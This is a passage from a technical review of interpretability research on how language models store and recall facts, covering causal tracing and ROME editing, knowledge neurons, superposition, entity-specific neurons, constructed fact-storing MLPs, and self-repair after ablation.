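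The best layer to edit also depends partly on what the editor wants to preserve. Hase and colleagues had the unedited GPT-J write short texts about each subject, then measured how much the edit lowered the probability the model assigned to those texts. Edits to later layers caused less of this unintended change than edits to earlier ones, although earlier layers tended to do better on most other scores.

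### Newer models

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, came closer to comparing layers separately for each fact. They used a revised version of ROME to edit every fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B. They then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for the whole dataset, which they call a golden layer.

Choosing a layer separately for each fact helped very little. On CounterFact, rewrite accuracy in GPT-2 XL was 1.000 with individual layers and 0.987 with one fixed layer, and in Gemma3-12B both scored 1.000. On WikiBio, a harder dataset with more room for improvement, individual layers scored 0.890 and the fixed layer 0.826 in GPT-2 XL, and 0.930 and 0.854 in Gemma3-12B. These gaps are probably too large, because picking the best of many measurements for each fact inflates the result. The golden layers overlapped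 across datasets but were in different parts of different models. The best place for an edit seems to depend much more on the model than on the fact.

Tracing did not reliably find the best layer to edit. On WikiBio, editing the layer it selected gave a rewrite accuracy of 0.689 in GPT-2 XL and 0.682 in Gemma3-12B, which is 14 and 17 points below the best fixed layer. Datta and colleagues reached 0.748 in GPT-2 XL with a different method. It computes how training would adjust each layer's weights towards the old answer and towards the new one, then picks the layer where the two adjustments have the largest inner product. Tracing still chose better layers than random selection did, so averaged over many facts it gives some guidance about where to edit.

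Tracing may be more useful for choosing which token to edit than which layer. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo tried edits at several positions in two models that fill in masked words. The edits worked best at the subject's last token, still worked well at its first, and were much less effective at positions after the subject. Edits succeeded across a broad range of layers. The best range overlapped with the traced one but did not match it, and Park and Jo chose their layers by testing edits directly. Hase and colleagues also credit tracing with pointing to the subject's last token, but they add that this claim, too, needs a fact-by-fact test.

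Other researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) traced facts in three model families and edited the six consecutive layers with the largest combined effect. The effect peaked at layer 14 in Qwen3-8B, layer 11 in OLMo2-7B and layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. Hochman and colleagues found that the necessary processing at the name usually finishes around layer 4.6 on average in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. The Llama peak is close to that point, but the Qwen peak is well after it. If both measurements are right, tracing in Qwen3-8B peaks at layers that the model can often do without.

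*Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses tracing to choose layers for editing general rules. Tracing effects peaked in earlier layers for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, and in middle layers for examples of it. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) chose layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B after a tracing run showed that severing the MLP layers had a much larger effect than severing attention. It also compared eight candidate groups of layers by editing the same 1,000 facts in each, which is a sensible precaution given the GPT-J results.

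### Why an edit can work away from the fact

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit may override information stored elsewhere. This is possible because all layers add to the same residual stream. An edit to layer 6 could then override a fact stored entirely in layer 17 without changing layer 17.

Hase and colleagues sum up a related hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had conjectured something similar about the middle layers. If the hypothesis is right, an editor can write a replacement into any suitable layer, but the replacement would also have to override the original entry, which would still be there. Hase and colleagues also see a problem with the hypothesis, because later layers depend on receiving the right input from earlier ones, and swapping layers arbitrarily does great damage to a model. Meng and colleagues had relied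 on evidence that reordering layers does little harm, so the two groups disagree about the effect of reordering as well as about the conclusion.

Hase and colleagues favour a third explanation, which is that tracing finds where a model carries information, while editing depends on where an intervention can change the output. This is easy to accept for the residual stream, but it needs more argument for the output of an MLP layer, because that output is the layer's own contribution. However, the layer could be amplifying or reformatting something that an earlier layer retrieved. Restoring its output would then help bring back the answer, even though the fact came from somewhere else.

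Finally, an edit may succeed because it acts at a stage the information must pass through. The model must turn the name into a vector that later attention can use, so an edit can interfere anywhere between the point where the name is recognizable and the point where attention reads from it. This would explain why one layer works for so many facts, why the subject's tokens are good places to edit, and why editing the last layer fails. It explains less well why ROME still scored above 96% at layer 25 of 28, because few attention layers remain after that point and they may not be the ones that normally extract the answer.

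All four explanations could be true whether a fact is stored in a single layer or spread over many, though the second requires that some layers hold the fact and others don't. The mismatch between tracing and editing therefore isn't evidence that facts are distributed.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show mathematically how an edit can work at a layer that doesn't contain the fact. An MLP layer has many more neurons than its output vector has entries, so some patterns of neuron activity have no effect on the output. Suppose one such pattern has the value 1 for "The Eiffel Tower is in" and −1 for "The Colosseum is in". Suppose also that a second pattern could push the model towards "Paris", but has the value 0 for both prompts. The two prompts then have the activities (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the layer contributes nothing to the difference between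 their answers.

An experimenter now patches from the first prompt into the second, but only along the direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which mixes the two patterns. The projections of the two activities on v are 1/√2 and −1/√2. The patched activity is the second prompt's activity plus the difference between these projections, multiplied by v:

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The second pattern has gone from 0 to 1, so the model may now output "Paris". Copying the whole activity vector would have given (1, 0) and changed nothing. The patch gave the layer an influence it didn't have before, through what Makelov and colleagues call a dormant pathway.

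"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" argues that patching activations along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit of the weights, the kind ROME makes, and offers this as an explanation of the GPT-J results. The explanation also fits ROME's derivation, which doesn't require the edited layer to have supplied the original answer.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) shows how much a good optimizer can achieve without a special location. The experiment studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B. Earlier work had used probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to find the 16 of its 1,024 attention heads whose activity best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a fixed vector at these heads made the model more truthful. When Wang and Veitch repeated this at 16 sets of randomly chosen heads, it worked much less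 well, which seemed to confirm that the probed heads were special.

They then used an optimizer to find the best edit for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads often did as well as the probed ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning across the whole model. The earlier comparison had shown a difference because it used a poor edit, whose direction was calculated from the same activations that had been used to select the heads. They also tried editing 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five of these edits matched full fine-tuning, though none of those five heads had scored well in the probing.

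Truthfulness is a general tendency, not a stored fact, so the experiment doesn't show that editing any head or layer could change a fact such as Angela Merkel's mother tongue. It is also not very surprising that truthfulness has no single location. But the experiment does show that a successful edit at a chosen site means little until someone has tried equally good edits at other sites. Wang and Veitch distinguish a weak claim of localization, that an edit at a place can change the behaviour, from a strong one, that the place is unique or at least necessary. A successful edit trivially proves the weak claim but gives no support to the strong one.

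### Edits aimed at the lookup stage

In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) reply that Hase and colleagues tested the wrong kind of localization. Causal tracing selects components by their effect on the final answer. Guo and colleagues expected such methods to favour components that extract and format the answer over those that look up the fact. Editing the extraction stage could change the model's output in one format but leave the original information in the residual stream, where the model could still use it to answer in other formats.

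They worked with Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. One set of facts linked each of 1,567 athletes to one of three sports. To find the lookup stage, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer, and selected the MLP layers where the probes' accuracy rose fastest. CounterFact has too many possible answers for this method, so they first identified the components that directly raise the right answer's score, and then the MLP layers that contribute most through those components. They fine-tuned only the selected parts, and gave the tracing-based selection the same number of parameters to adjust.

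The difference appeared mainly when the question format changed. On multiple-choice questions about 16 or 64 athletes whose sports had been edited, edits at the lookup layers produced the new answer more than 40 percentage points more often than edits located in other ways. Lookup edits also carried over best to multiple-choice questions on CounterFact. When Guo and colleagues changed the sport of all basketball, baseball or football players at once, most methods did about equally well, presumably because the models could learn such a change as a general rule.

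They also tested whether the old facts were still in the models by retraining each edited model on the true sports of half the edited athletes and asking it about the other half. After edits based on causal tracing, up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten answers came back, compared with about 20% after lookup edits. Since knowing one athlete's sport is little help in predicting another's, the recovered answers had probably survived the edit in some form. Similarly, probes could still recover the original sport from early layers almost perfectly after tracing-based edits, but much less often after lookup edits.

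Guo and colleagues therefore agree with Hase and colleagues about causal tracing, since edits guided by it often did no better in Guo and colleagues' tests than updating the whole model. The two groups disagree about whether this discredits localization in general. The rewrite score can't settle that disagreement, because an edit could get a perfect score by changing the model's response to one phrasing of the fact while leaving the fact recoverable in every other way.

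However, an edit in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, so it could be robust because of its position and not because the fact was stored there. Guo and colleagues report that lookup edits also beat edits to randomly selected MLP layers, but a stricter control would use equally early MLP layers that the lookup analysis had ruled out. The probe results for the athletes are also somewhat circular, because the researchers used probes for an athlete's sport both to choose the layers and to judge the edits. Retraining distinguished the methods only for the individual athletes. On CounterFact, it recovered almost nothing after any of the edits.

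Even on the most favourable interpretation, these experiments locate a stage of processing shared by many facts. They provide no evidence that one athlete's sport is stored in a different layer from another's.

### What would settle the question

One of the two arguments for the localist view fails, because successful edits don't confirm that tracing has found where a fact is stored. Nothing in the GPT-J results suggests that each fact has its own layer. The weaker claim that early and middle MLP layers do most of the lookup still stands, and Guo and colleagues provide better evidence for it than ROME did.

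Being able to change a fact at almost any layer does little to support Ramsey, Stich and Garon's argument, which requires that facts can't be changed separately. But these edits also don't show that the original facts were separate, because overriding an answer is different from removing what produced it.

The third view is consistent with the mismatch because it doesn't require a fact to be stored in one place. This is only a modest advantage, since every other account can also explain the result. Budding's argument can no longer rely on editing to confirm what tracing has found.

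A better experiment would use facts whose location is known in advance. A researcher could teach a model several hundred invented facts, training only one MLP layer for each group, and then trace and edit every fact at every layer. The edits would have to be small enough that many fail, so that success could vary. If tracing did not pick out the trained layers, it would be a poor guide to storage, and we could learn nothing about where facts are from its failure to predict edits. If tracing did find those layers but small edits worked equally well at other layers, editing would be a poor test of storage even when a fact has a definite location.

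Invented facts added this way might differ from those a model learns in ordinary training, so the second step would be to try removing a real fact, such as Merkel's mother tongue. As a control, the researcher would delete the same amount from an equally early layer with a weak trace. If only the deletion at the traced layer erased the fact while leaving other facts about her intact, and retraining on other people's mother tongues didn't restore it, that would be good evidence that the traced layer stored the fact.

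## Whether looking up a fact takes a few neurons or many

Even if tracing identified the layer that supplies Merkel's mother tongue, that layer would have thousands of neurons. A more precise version of the localist view is that each fact depends on only a handful of them.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT, an early transformer that fills in a blank and can use the words on both sides of it. They gave it prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank, and scored the MLP neurons at the position of the blank. If w̄ is a neuron's normal activation, and P(w) is the probability of "Dublin" when the experimenter sets that activation to w, then

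score = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα = P(w̄) − P(0)

The integral adds up the changes in probability as the neuron's activation goes from zero to its normal value. The score is therefore how much the probability of "Dublin" would fall if the experimenter switched off that one neuron. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral in 20 steps.

Each fact came in about nine wordings. For each wording, the researchers kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one. They then kept only neurons shared by at least 70% of a fact's wordings, and raised or lowered this threshold until the average fact had between two and five neurons. The resulting average of 4.13 therefore reflects the method's settings and doesn't show how many neurons BERT uses to look up a fact.

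Switching off a fact's knowledge neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. These are relative changes, so a probability of 0.50 would fall to about 0.36. When Dai and colleagues instead chose the most active neurons, switching them off lowered the probability by only 1.5%. But the score they used to choose knowledge neurons already measures how much probability the answer loses without each neuron, so some drop was close to guaranteed. Most of the probability also remained, so the rest of the network could still support the answer.

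The evidence that these neurons are specific to certain facts is more informative. Two facts with different relations shared an average of 0.09 knowledge neurons, while two with the same relation shared 1.23. The neurons also responded selectively to text from the web. Among passages that mention both Ireland and Dublin, the neurons for Ireland's capital responded most strongly to those that call Dublin the capital, and only weakly to one that calls it an iconic destination.

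To change a fact, Dai and colleagues subtracted the old answer's vector from the neurons' outgoing weights and added eight times the new answer's vector. The new answer became BERT's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, but never when they changed random neurons instead. ROME, which adjusts the weights of a whole layer, succeeds far more often, though on a more lenient test.

### Doubts about knowledge neurons

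In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied the same method to grammar. In BERT they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Switching off the second made other plural words less likely too. It also affected "scattered", which isn't grammatically plural but usually comes before plural nouns. They concluded that such neurons reflect which words tend to occur together, and called the idea that the neurons store knowledge "at best, an oversimplification".

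Editing the neurons also had weak effects. In the grammar tests, it reversed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier tests in which such edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

The grammar result shows that the method finds neurons that favour a word, whatever the reason. It doesn't show that facts need many neurons, since a network could have one neuron for plurals and a few others for Ireland's capital. Nor can we tell by counting neurons whether favouring certain words amounts to knowledge.

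In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether different wordings of a fact depend on the same neurons. They identified the neurons for each wording separately, then divided the number that appeared for more than one wording by the number of distinct neurons found. If three wordings depend on the neurons {a, b}, {b, c} and {d, e}, only b appears more than once, so the score is 1/5, or 0.2. In LLaMA3-8b, 77% of facts were classed as inconsistent under all three methods of finding neurons, with average scores of about 0.03. Even the facts classed as consistent averaged only 0.16 to 0.19, slightly below the score in the example above.

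Chen and colleagues then erased the neurons for one wording of each inconsistent fact. On a scale from 0 to 1, this scored 0.34 for suppressing the answer to that wording and 0.04 for suppressing the answer to the other wordings. Erasing the neurons for every wording raised the score for the other wordings to 0.40, but also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. They conclude that these neurons belong to a particular query, not to a fact, and that attention helps select the right ones for each query.

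This conclusion may apply only to the last steps of recall. Dai and colleagues measured neurons at the blank and found most knowledge neurons in BERT's top layers, where the answer is nearly determined. Different wordings could use different neurons there even if the model looked up the fact the same way each time. In a left-to-right model such as LLaMA3-8b, two prompts that begin with the same name produce identical vectors at that name, so any difference in the neurons they use must arise at later words. The results are evidence against knowledge neurons being the place where a fact is stored, but they don't show that the lookup at the name changes with the wording.

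Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, reports that switching off such neurons can even make the right answer more likely. For each of 20 factual prompts, Balogh switched off the 20 highest-scoring neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 Small. The probability of the right answer rose by 8 percentage points on average, increasing for 17 prompts and clearly falling for only one. Several of the same neurons scored highly for nearly every prompt, and Balogh interprets them as steering the model towards common words such as "the" rather than storing facts.

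This is a single-author preprint about one layer of a small model, so it can't outweigh the results from BERT. The result is also puzzling because, by the formula above, switching off any one high-scoring neuron should lower the probability of the answer, yet the probability rose when all 20 were off. Either the neurons interact strongly, or Balogh's scores differ from those the formula defines. The layer is also the last one, well after the early and middle layers where most of the lookup seems to happen.

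### Superposition

Superposition is also a general reason to expect that most facts don't have neurons of their own, because a network that represents more items than it has neurons must let their patterns overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three items. We can give the items these patterns, which point in evenly spaced directions around a circle:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

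To read an item, the next layer calculates the overlap between that item's pattern and the current activity. If only A is present, the readings for A, B and C are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero, as many neurons do, turns these into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present, their readings are about 0.5 each, so the network can still detect both. But if all three are present, their patterns cancel out and the activity is (0, 0), the same as when none is present. Superposition therefore works well only when few items are present at once.

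The savings are much greater in larger layers. A layer can have at most as many non-overlapping patterns as it has neurons, but the number of patterns that overlap only slightly can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

Superposition can make experiments on single neurons misleading. If an experimenter switches off the first neuron in the example, A disappears, while the readings for B and C fall only from 1 to 0.75. The experimenter might conclude that the neuron is used only for A, although B and C use it too. A large, selective effect shows only that an item depends heavily on the neuron.

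### An attempt to take a lookup apart

In December 2023, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a detailed attempt to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model looks up one kind of fact. They expected facts to be a clear case of superposition, because a model benefits from storing as many as it can and rarely needs two of the same kind at one token. At "Jordan", for instance, it may need Michael Jordan's sport but not Babe Ruth's.

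The researchers studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model, recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football, with prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Early attention layers combined the parts of the name at its last token, and MLP layers 2 to 6 then made the sport available there. When the researchers reduced the circuit to these five MLP layers, it still gave the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes, while random guessing would be right for about a third. After these layers, the researchers could read the sport from the token's vector, where it was represented as a direction.

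Cutting the connections between the five layers that get from a name to a sport disrupted the lookup, which means that later layers depend on what earlier ones have computed. This is evidence against the simplest hypothesis, that the lookup takes a single step. Under that hypothesis, certain neurons would respond only to "Michael" and "Jordan" together and would directly add information about basketball. The layers would then work side by side, and cutting the connections between them should do little harm.

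A second hypothesis is that the earlier layers work like a hash function, giving similar names unrelated codes so that two athletes called Michael no longer look alike. Later layers would then map each code to a sport. If these were two distinct stages, the sport should become readable only in the second. Instead, it became gradually clearer over the five layers, and no single layer supplied it. A looser version, in which layers do some hashing and some lookup, could fit these results, but the team did not find a mechanism that would confirm it.

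They wrote that they had "fallen short of the main goal" of understanding this computation in superposition. Their best guess was that the layers work as a lookup table with little further structure to interpret, though they could not rule out such structure. They recommended treating these layers as a black box and studying the vectors the layers produce.

Failing to break a computation into understandable parts does not show that it has none. The team may have looked for the wrong kind of part, such as single neurons when the relevant units were directions. A lack of data probably doesn't explain the failure, because in unpublished experiments the team also studied toy networks that had memorized arbitrary labels for pairs of whole numbers. The team knew every item stored in these networks but found them no easier to interpret.

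There is also good reason to suspect that little structure remains to be found. No general rule leads from Michael Jordan's name to basketball, so the steps in between need not correspond to anything we have a word for. Even if those steps can't be understood, the facts could still be stored separately, just as one entry in a telephone directory can be corrected without changing the others, although no rule connects names to numbers. The athlete study investigated the steps. Testing whether the facts are separate would require removing one athlete's sport and checking whether the model still gives the correct sport for every other athlete.

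### Neurons for people and places

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* describes a more successful search for important neurons, but the search covered people, places and other entities rather than facts. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

The experimenters chose 200 popular entities and built prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". They recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name and measured how far its activation was from its usual level on 399 unrelated prompts, in standard deviations. If z is this distance, then

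stability score = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

A neuron with values of 9, 10 and 11 on three prompts scores about 122, while one with values of 0, 10 and 20 scores only about 12 because its response is much less steady, even though the average is the same. The highest-scoring neuron for each entity became its candidate cell. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six of 28 layers.

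Some neuron always scores highest, so the ranking alone doesn't show that the model uses that neuron. To test whether it does, the experimenters multiplied each neuron's activation by factors down to −3. A negative factor reverses the neuron's effect, which is a harsher intervention than switching it off. In the test for Barack Obama, the score for recalling facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed this kind of test.

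They also tried to recover an entity's facts without using its name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", gave the "X" an average of the vectors for many entities, and then activated one entity's cells. On 109 questions the model could answer when the name was present, the start of a correct answer was among its five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time. With no cell activated, or with another entity's cell, this happened 1.8% of the time. For most of the entities where this worked, a single cell was enough.

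The difference from the controls is striking, but the method made a strong result easier to get. For each entity, the experimenters tried nine activation strengths, up to 200 times the neuron's normal difference from the average, and reported the best result. An activation that strong may show what the model could do with a neuron rather than what the neuron contributes in ordinary text.

The evidence is also much weaker outside the Qwen family:

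| Model | Cells that passed the suppression test (of 200) | Entities recovered by activating their cells |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in Qwen2.5-7B, only 75 of the original 200 entities (37.5%) passed both tests. The instruction-tuned version still had the same top-ranked cell for 190 entities. Qwen3-8B, a newer model from the same family, showed a weaker version of the pattern.

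In Qwen2.5-7B, the same cells also responded to different forms of a name, but the tests used only one example of each kind of variation. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same cell. "FBI" and its full form also shared a cell, as did "Paris" written in several scripts. In the four models from other families, an altered name led to exactly the same cell only 30% to 50% of the time.

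In the published list, Madrid shares a neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the experimenters measured neurons at the last token of the name, so these neurons may respond partly to the word rather than the entity. That can't fully explain every neuron, because the one for Paris also responds to the name in another script.

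The result can be reconciled with superposition. The first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B have roughly 114,000 neurons, enough for a few thousand famous people and places to have their own, but not for the millions of people listed in a database such as Wikidata. A model could have dedicated neurons for some very common names and use overlapping patterns for the rest. The experimenters selected popular entities, so their results can't show how famous an entity must be to have its own neuron.

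### Access and storage

An entity cell might still store facts about a person, even though it is not where one particular fact is stored. Whether it does depends on the fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream.

For Obama, this vector could be a label that only identifies him, which later layers would use as a key to look up his wife, party and birthplace. Those facts would then be stored outside the neuron. Alternatively, the vector could already be a sum of directions for the three facts, from which later attention selects the relevant one. The neuron's outgoing weights would then store all three facts together, though each could still have its own direction.

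Suppressing and activating the cell can't distinguish these possibilities, because both predict that reversing the cell's effect damages everything the model recalls about Obama and that activating the cell can restore all of it. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* favours the first interpretation and describes the cells as gating access to "distributed factual circuits". On this interpretation, an entity cell works somewhat like the index on a computer's disk, but with one entry for a whole person rather than one for each fact.

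The experimenters tried to change a single fact, the name of Obama's wife, by searching for a vector to add at the layer of his cell. But they tried this for only one person and checked for side effects on the same six facts that the search was set up to preserve, so the test gives little evidence about whether other facts would stay unchanged.

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) shows how the second possibility can work in a small transformer. Each subject has a vector with one block for each relation. Merkel's vector could contain a code for "German" in its first block, "politician" in its second and "Hamburg" in its third. When the prompt asks for her mother tongue, the MLP layers keep the first block and set the others to zero. The layers can zero the unwanted blocks by adding a large negative number to them before the step that removes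 negative values.

With R relations and N subjects, the vectors need a length of only about R log N, so squaring the number of subjects doubles the length. Total storage is no smaller than in other designs, because every subject still needs its own vector. But the MLP layers store none of the facts and only select the answer.

That arrangement was designed, but Ravfogel and colleagues also found a similar one in networks they trained on invented facts. Each subject's vector was approximately the sum of vectors for its attributes. When they froze the MLP and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, the MLP could retrieve an entirely new set of facts without further training. If it had been storing the original facts, it should have failed.

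This is good evidence that facts can share neurons and still be separate, at least in one-layer networks where each subject is a single token. The solution doesn't transfer directly to names of several tokens, because the model has no ready-made vector for the whole name. Some layers must first build one, and Google DeepMind's team could not explain that step. Real facts may also depend on one another in ways that random invented facts do not. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) suggests that geometric memories may be hard to edit, because the network doesn't store each piece of information independently.

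### MLPs built to hold chosen facts

Because trained weights are hard to interpret, researchers can also construct weights themselves. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues built MLPs that return a chosen value for each of a set of keys. An encoder turns each key into a short code, and a decoder turns the code into the value. For F facts, the code needs only about log F numbers, because even a random projection to about that length can keep F different vectors distinguishable.

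The number of parameters needed to store F facts grows in proportion to F log F, which is the theoretical minimum. If each of F keys can have any of F values, recording one fact takes log₂ F bits, and recording all of them takes F log₂ F bits. Each fact needs about 10 bits when there are a thousand facts and about 20 when there are a million, so going from a thousand to a million multiplies the parameters by about 2,000 and roughly halves the number of facts per parameter. MLPs that Dugan and colleagues trained in the ordinary way scaled at the same rate, but earlier constructions needed more than a hundred times as many parameters as trained MLPs.

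The number of facts an MLP could store also depended on how tightly packed the values were. A measure of this packing predicted the capacity of both trained and constructed MLPs (R² above 0.97). Storing values that are hard to tell apart takes more parameters, much as overlapping keys made editing difficult in the two-weight memory.

In this construction, the facts share weights extensively, since no section of the decoder is reserved for any one fact and every code passes through the same few dimensions. An MLP can therefore share weights across facts and still recall each one exactly, even when it stores them about as efficiently as possible. But exact recall doesn't show that the facts are separate, because Network A also gave the right answer for every proposition it had learned, and Ramsey, Stich and Garon never denied that it stored them.

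Dugan and colleagues also placed such MLPs inside one-layer transformers. They had to remove the residual connections and prevent attention from storing facts itself so that the transformers would rely on the MLPs. They could then replace one trained MLP with another and get the new facts without further training. When a tenth of the facts were different, replacing the MLP scored twice as well as the best earlier editing methods. The result shows that the store of facts can be separate from the rest of the network, but not that the facts are separate from one another, because the experimenters replaced the whole store.

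### Separating one fact from the rest

Little evidence supports the claim that each fact has a few neurons of its own. Knowledge neurons account for only part of an answer's probability, and in newer models the set of neurons changes with the wording of the question. The evidence for entity cells is stronger, at least in Qwen2.5-7B, but they correspond to people and places rather than single facts.

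The athlete study is the closest match in a full-size language model to what Ramsey, Stich and Garon reported about Network A. In both cases, researchers looked inside a network and found no separate part for each stored item. But the 1990 argument depends on the stronger conclusion that no such separation exists, which the athlete study doesn't establish.

This evidence best fits the view that facts can be separate while sharing storage. Google DeepMind's team could read an athlete's sport as a direction, even though they could not explain how the model produced it, and the small networks of Ravfogel and colleagues had a direction for each attribute. This view still lacks a demonstration in a large model that removing one such direction removes one fact and no others.

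Entity cells would let an experimenter test whether one fact about a person can be removed without the others. The experimenter could estimate a direction for "born in Hawaii" from other people born there and subtract it from the outgoing weights of the Obama cell. If the model could then no longer recall his birthplace, however the question was worded, but still recalled his wife and party, the cell would store his birthplace in a separable form. If it could still recall his birthplace, the cell would probably be only a label, or the model would have another way to reach the answer. If it lost facts about him indiscriminately, the estimated direction would not have isolated his birthplace. As a control, the experimenter would subtract an equally large vector in a random direction.

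The experiment should also include less famous people, whose facts are more likely to depend on overlapping patterns. For them, there may be no single neuron to edit, so the experimenter would have to remove a direction from the combined output of several layers. If this could remove one fact and leave the facts about other people with similar names intact, it would matter much less how many neurons the lookup takes.

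## Whether the same fact can be recalled by several routes

If a model still gave Obama's birthplace after an experimenter tried to remove it from his entity cell, it might have a second way to reach the answer. Researchers have reported three kinds of redundancy that could explain such a result. Several parts of a model may contribute to the right answer in an ordinary run, other parts may compensate when an experimenter disables one, and different sequences of layers may turn the same name into a vector that yields the same answer. These have different implications for how a model stores facts, though they are easy to confuse.

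### Contributions that add up

For *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda measured which parts of Pythia-2.8b raise the score of the right answer. They used 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model's scores depend almost linearly on the final vector of the residual stream, so the researchers could calculate how much each attention head or MLP layer adds to the score of "basketball". They could also divide each head's contribution between the name and the relation words.

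This division gives three kinds of head. Subject heads get more than ten times as much of their contribution from the name as from the relation words, relation heads have the opposite ratio, and mixed heads fall in between. Subject heads extract much the same attributes whatever the question. For example, one of them still raises the score of "basketball" when the prompt is "Michael Jordan is from the country of". The MLP layers at the end of the prompt are a fourth mechanism, and they raise the scores of many answers of the right type, such as the names of sports.

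Head 15 in layer 22, a mixed head, shows how the contributions combine. On the sport prompt, it adds 0.397 to the score of "basketball" by reading Jordan's name and 1.026 by reading the relation words, for a reported total of 1.427. The small remainder presumably comes from the word "Fact" at the start. The relation words alone would put "games" slightly ahead, at 1.082. But the name adds only about 0.27 to "games", for a total of 1.354, so "basketball" scores higher.

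Across the dataset, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's score, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%, leaving out a few components that lower the score. Recall depends on most of these contributions. For the sport prompts, the average loss corresponds to a probability of about 51% for the right answer. Removing the subject heads' contribution to the final score lowers this to about 45%, while removing the relation heads' contribution lowers it to 9%, the mixed heads' to 5% and the MLP layers' to 2%.

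These mechanisms are therefore not backups for one another. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda compare them to a test for whether a number is divisible by six. The test gives one point if the number is even and another if it is divisible by three, and it requires more than 1.5 points, so a number must meet both conditions to pass.

Relation heads and MLP layers supply over half of the score, but in this model they do much the same for every athlete, so they aren't routes to the fact about Jordan. Subject heads and mixed heads do carry information about him, but they read it from the vector at his name, where earlier layers have already put it. Several heads can read an attribute from one vector even if the model stores that attribute only once.

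The mechanisms also become harder to separate in larger models. In Pythia-6.9b, one attention head attends only to the relation words but still promotes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation words to the athlete's name, the head promoted the same set of sports for every athlete, so information about the athlete had evidently reached the relation words before the head read them.

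### Repair after damage

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that removing one layer's output usually lowers the score of a model's top answer by less than the layer directly contributed to it, so the contributions don't simply add up. They studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 CounterFact prompts. At the end of each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output from other prompts, using 15 replacements for each. They then compared the fall in the top answer's score with the layer's direct contribution.

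In one example, McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then contributed much more to the answer than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the hydra effect. Late MLP layers compensated differently: they lowered the top answer's score in the intact model, but lowered it less when the attention layer that had been raising it was missing. In the middle layers, where these two responses were strongest, together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

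Only the response of layer 20 looks like a backup. To see why the MLP response is different, suppose that one part of a model adds 1 point to the right answer's score and a later part responds by subtracting 0.7, leaving 0.3. Removing the first part also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. The model seems to have repaired 70% of the damage, though no other part can supply the answer. By layer 23 of the 32, almost all of the compensation in Chinchilla came from MLP layers.

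Even layer 20's response doesn't require a second stored copy of the fact. McGrath and colleagues replaced outputs only at the end of the prompt, so the vector at the subject's name was intact. Layer 20 could have read from that vector the information layer 18 normally supplies. Their result is good evidence for redundancy in how the model extracts an answer, but they didn't test whether the weights that look up the fact have a backup.

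Chinchilla repaired itself even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The experiment therefore ruled out earlier researchers' suspicion that models learn to repair themselves because of dropout.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead of whole layers and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They defined self-repair as the difference between the actual change in the right token's score and the change expected from the head's direct contribution. For example, if a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, then

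self-repair = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

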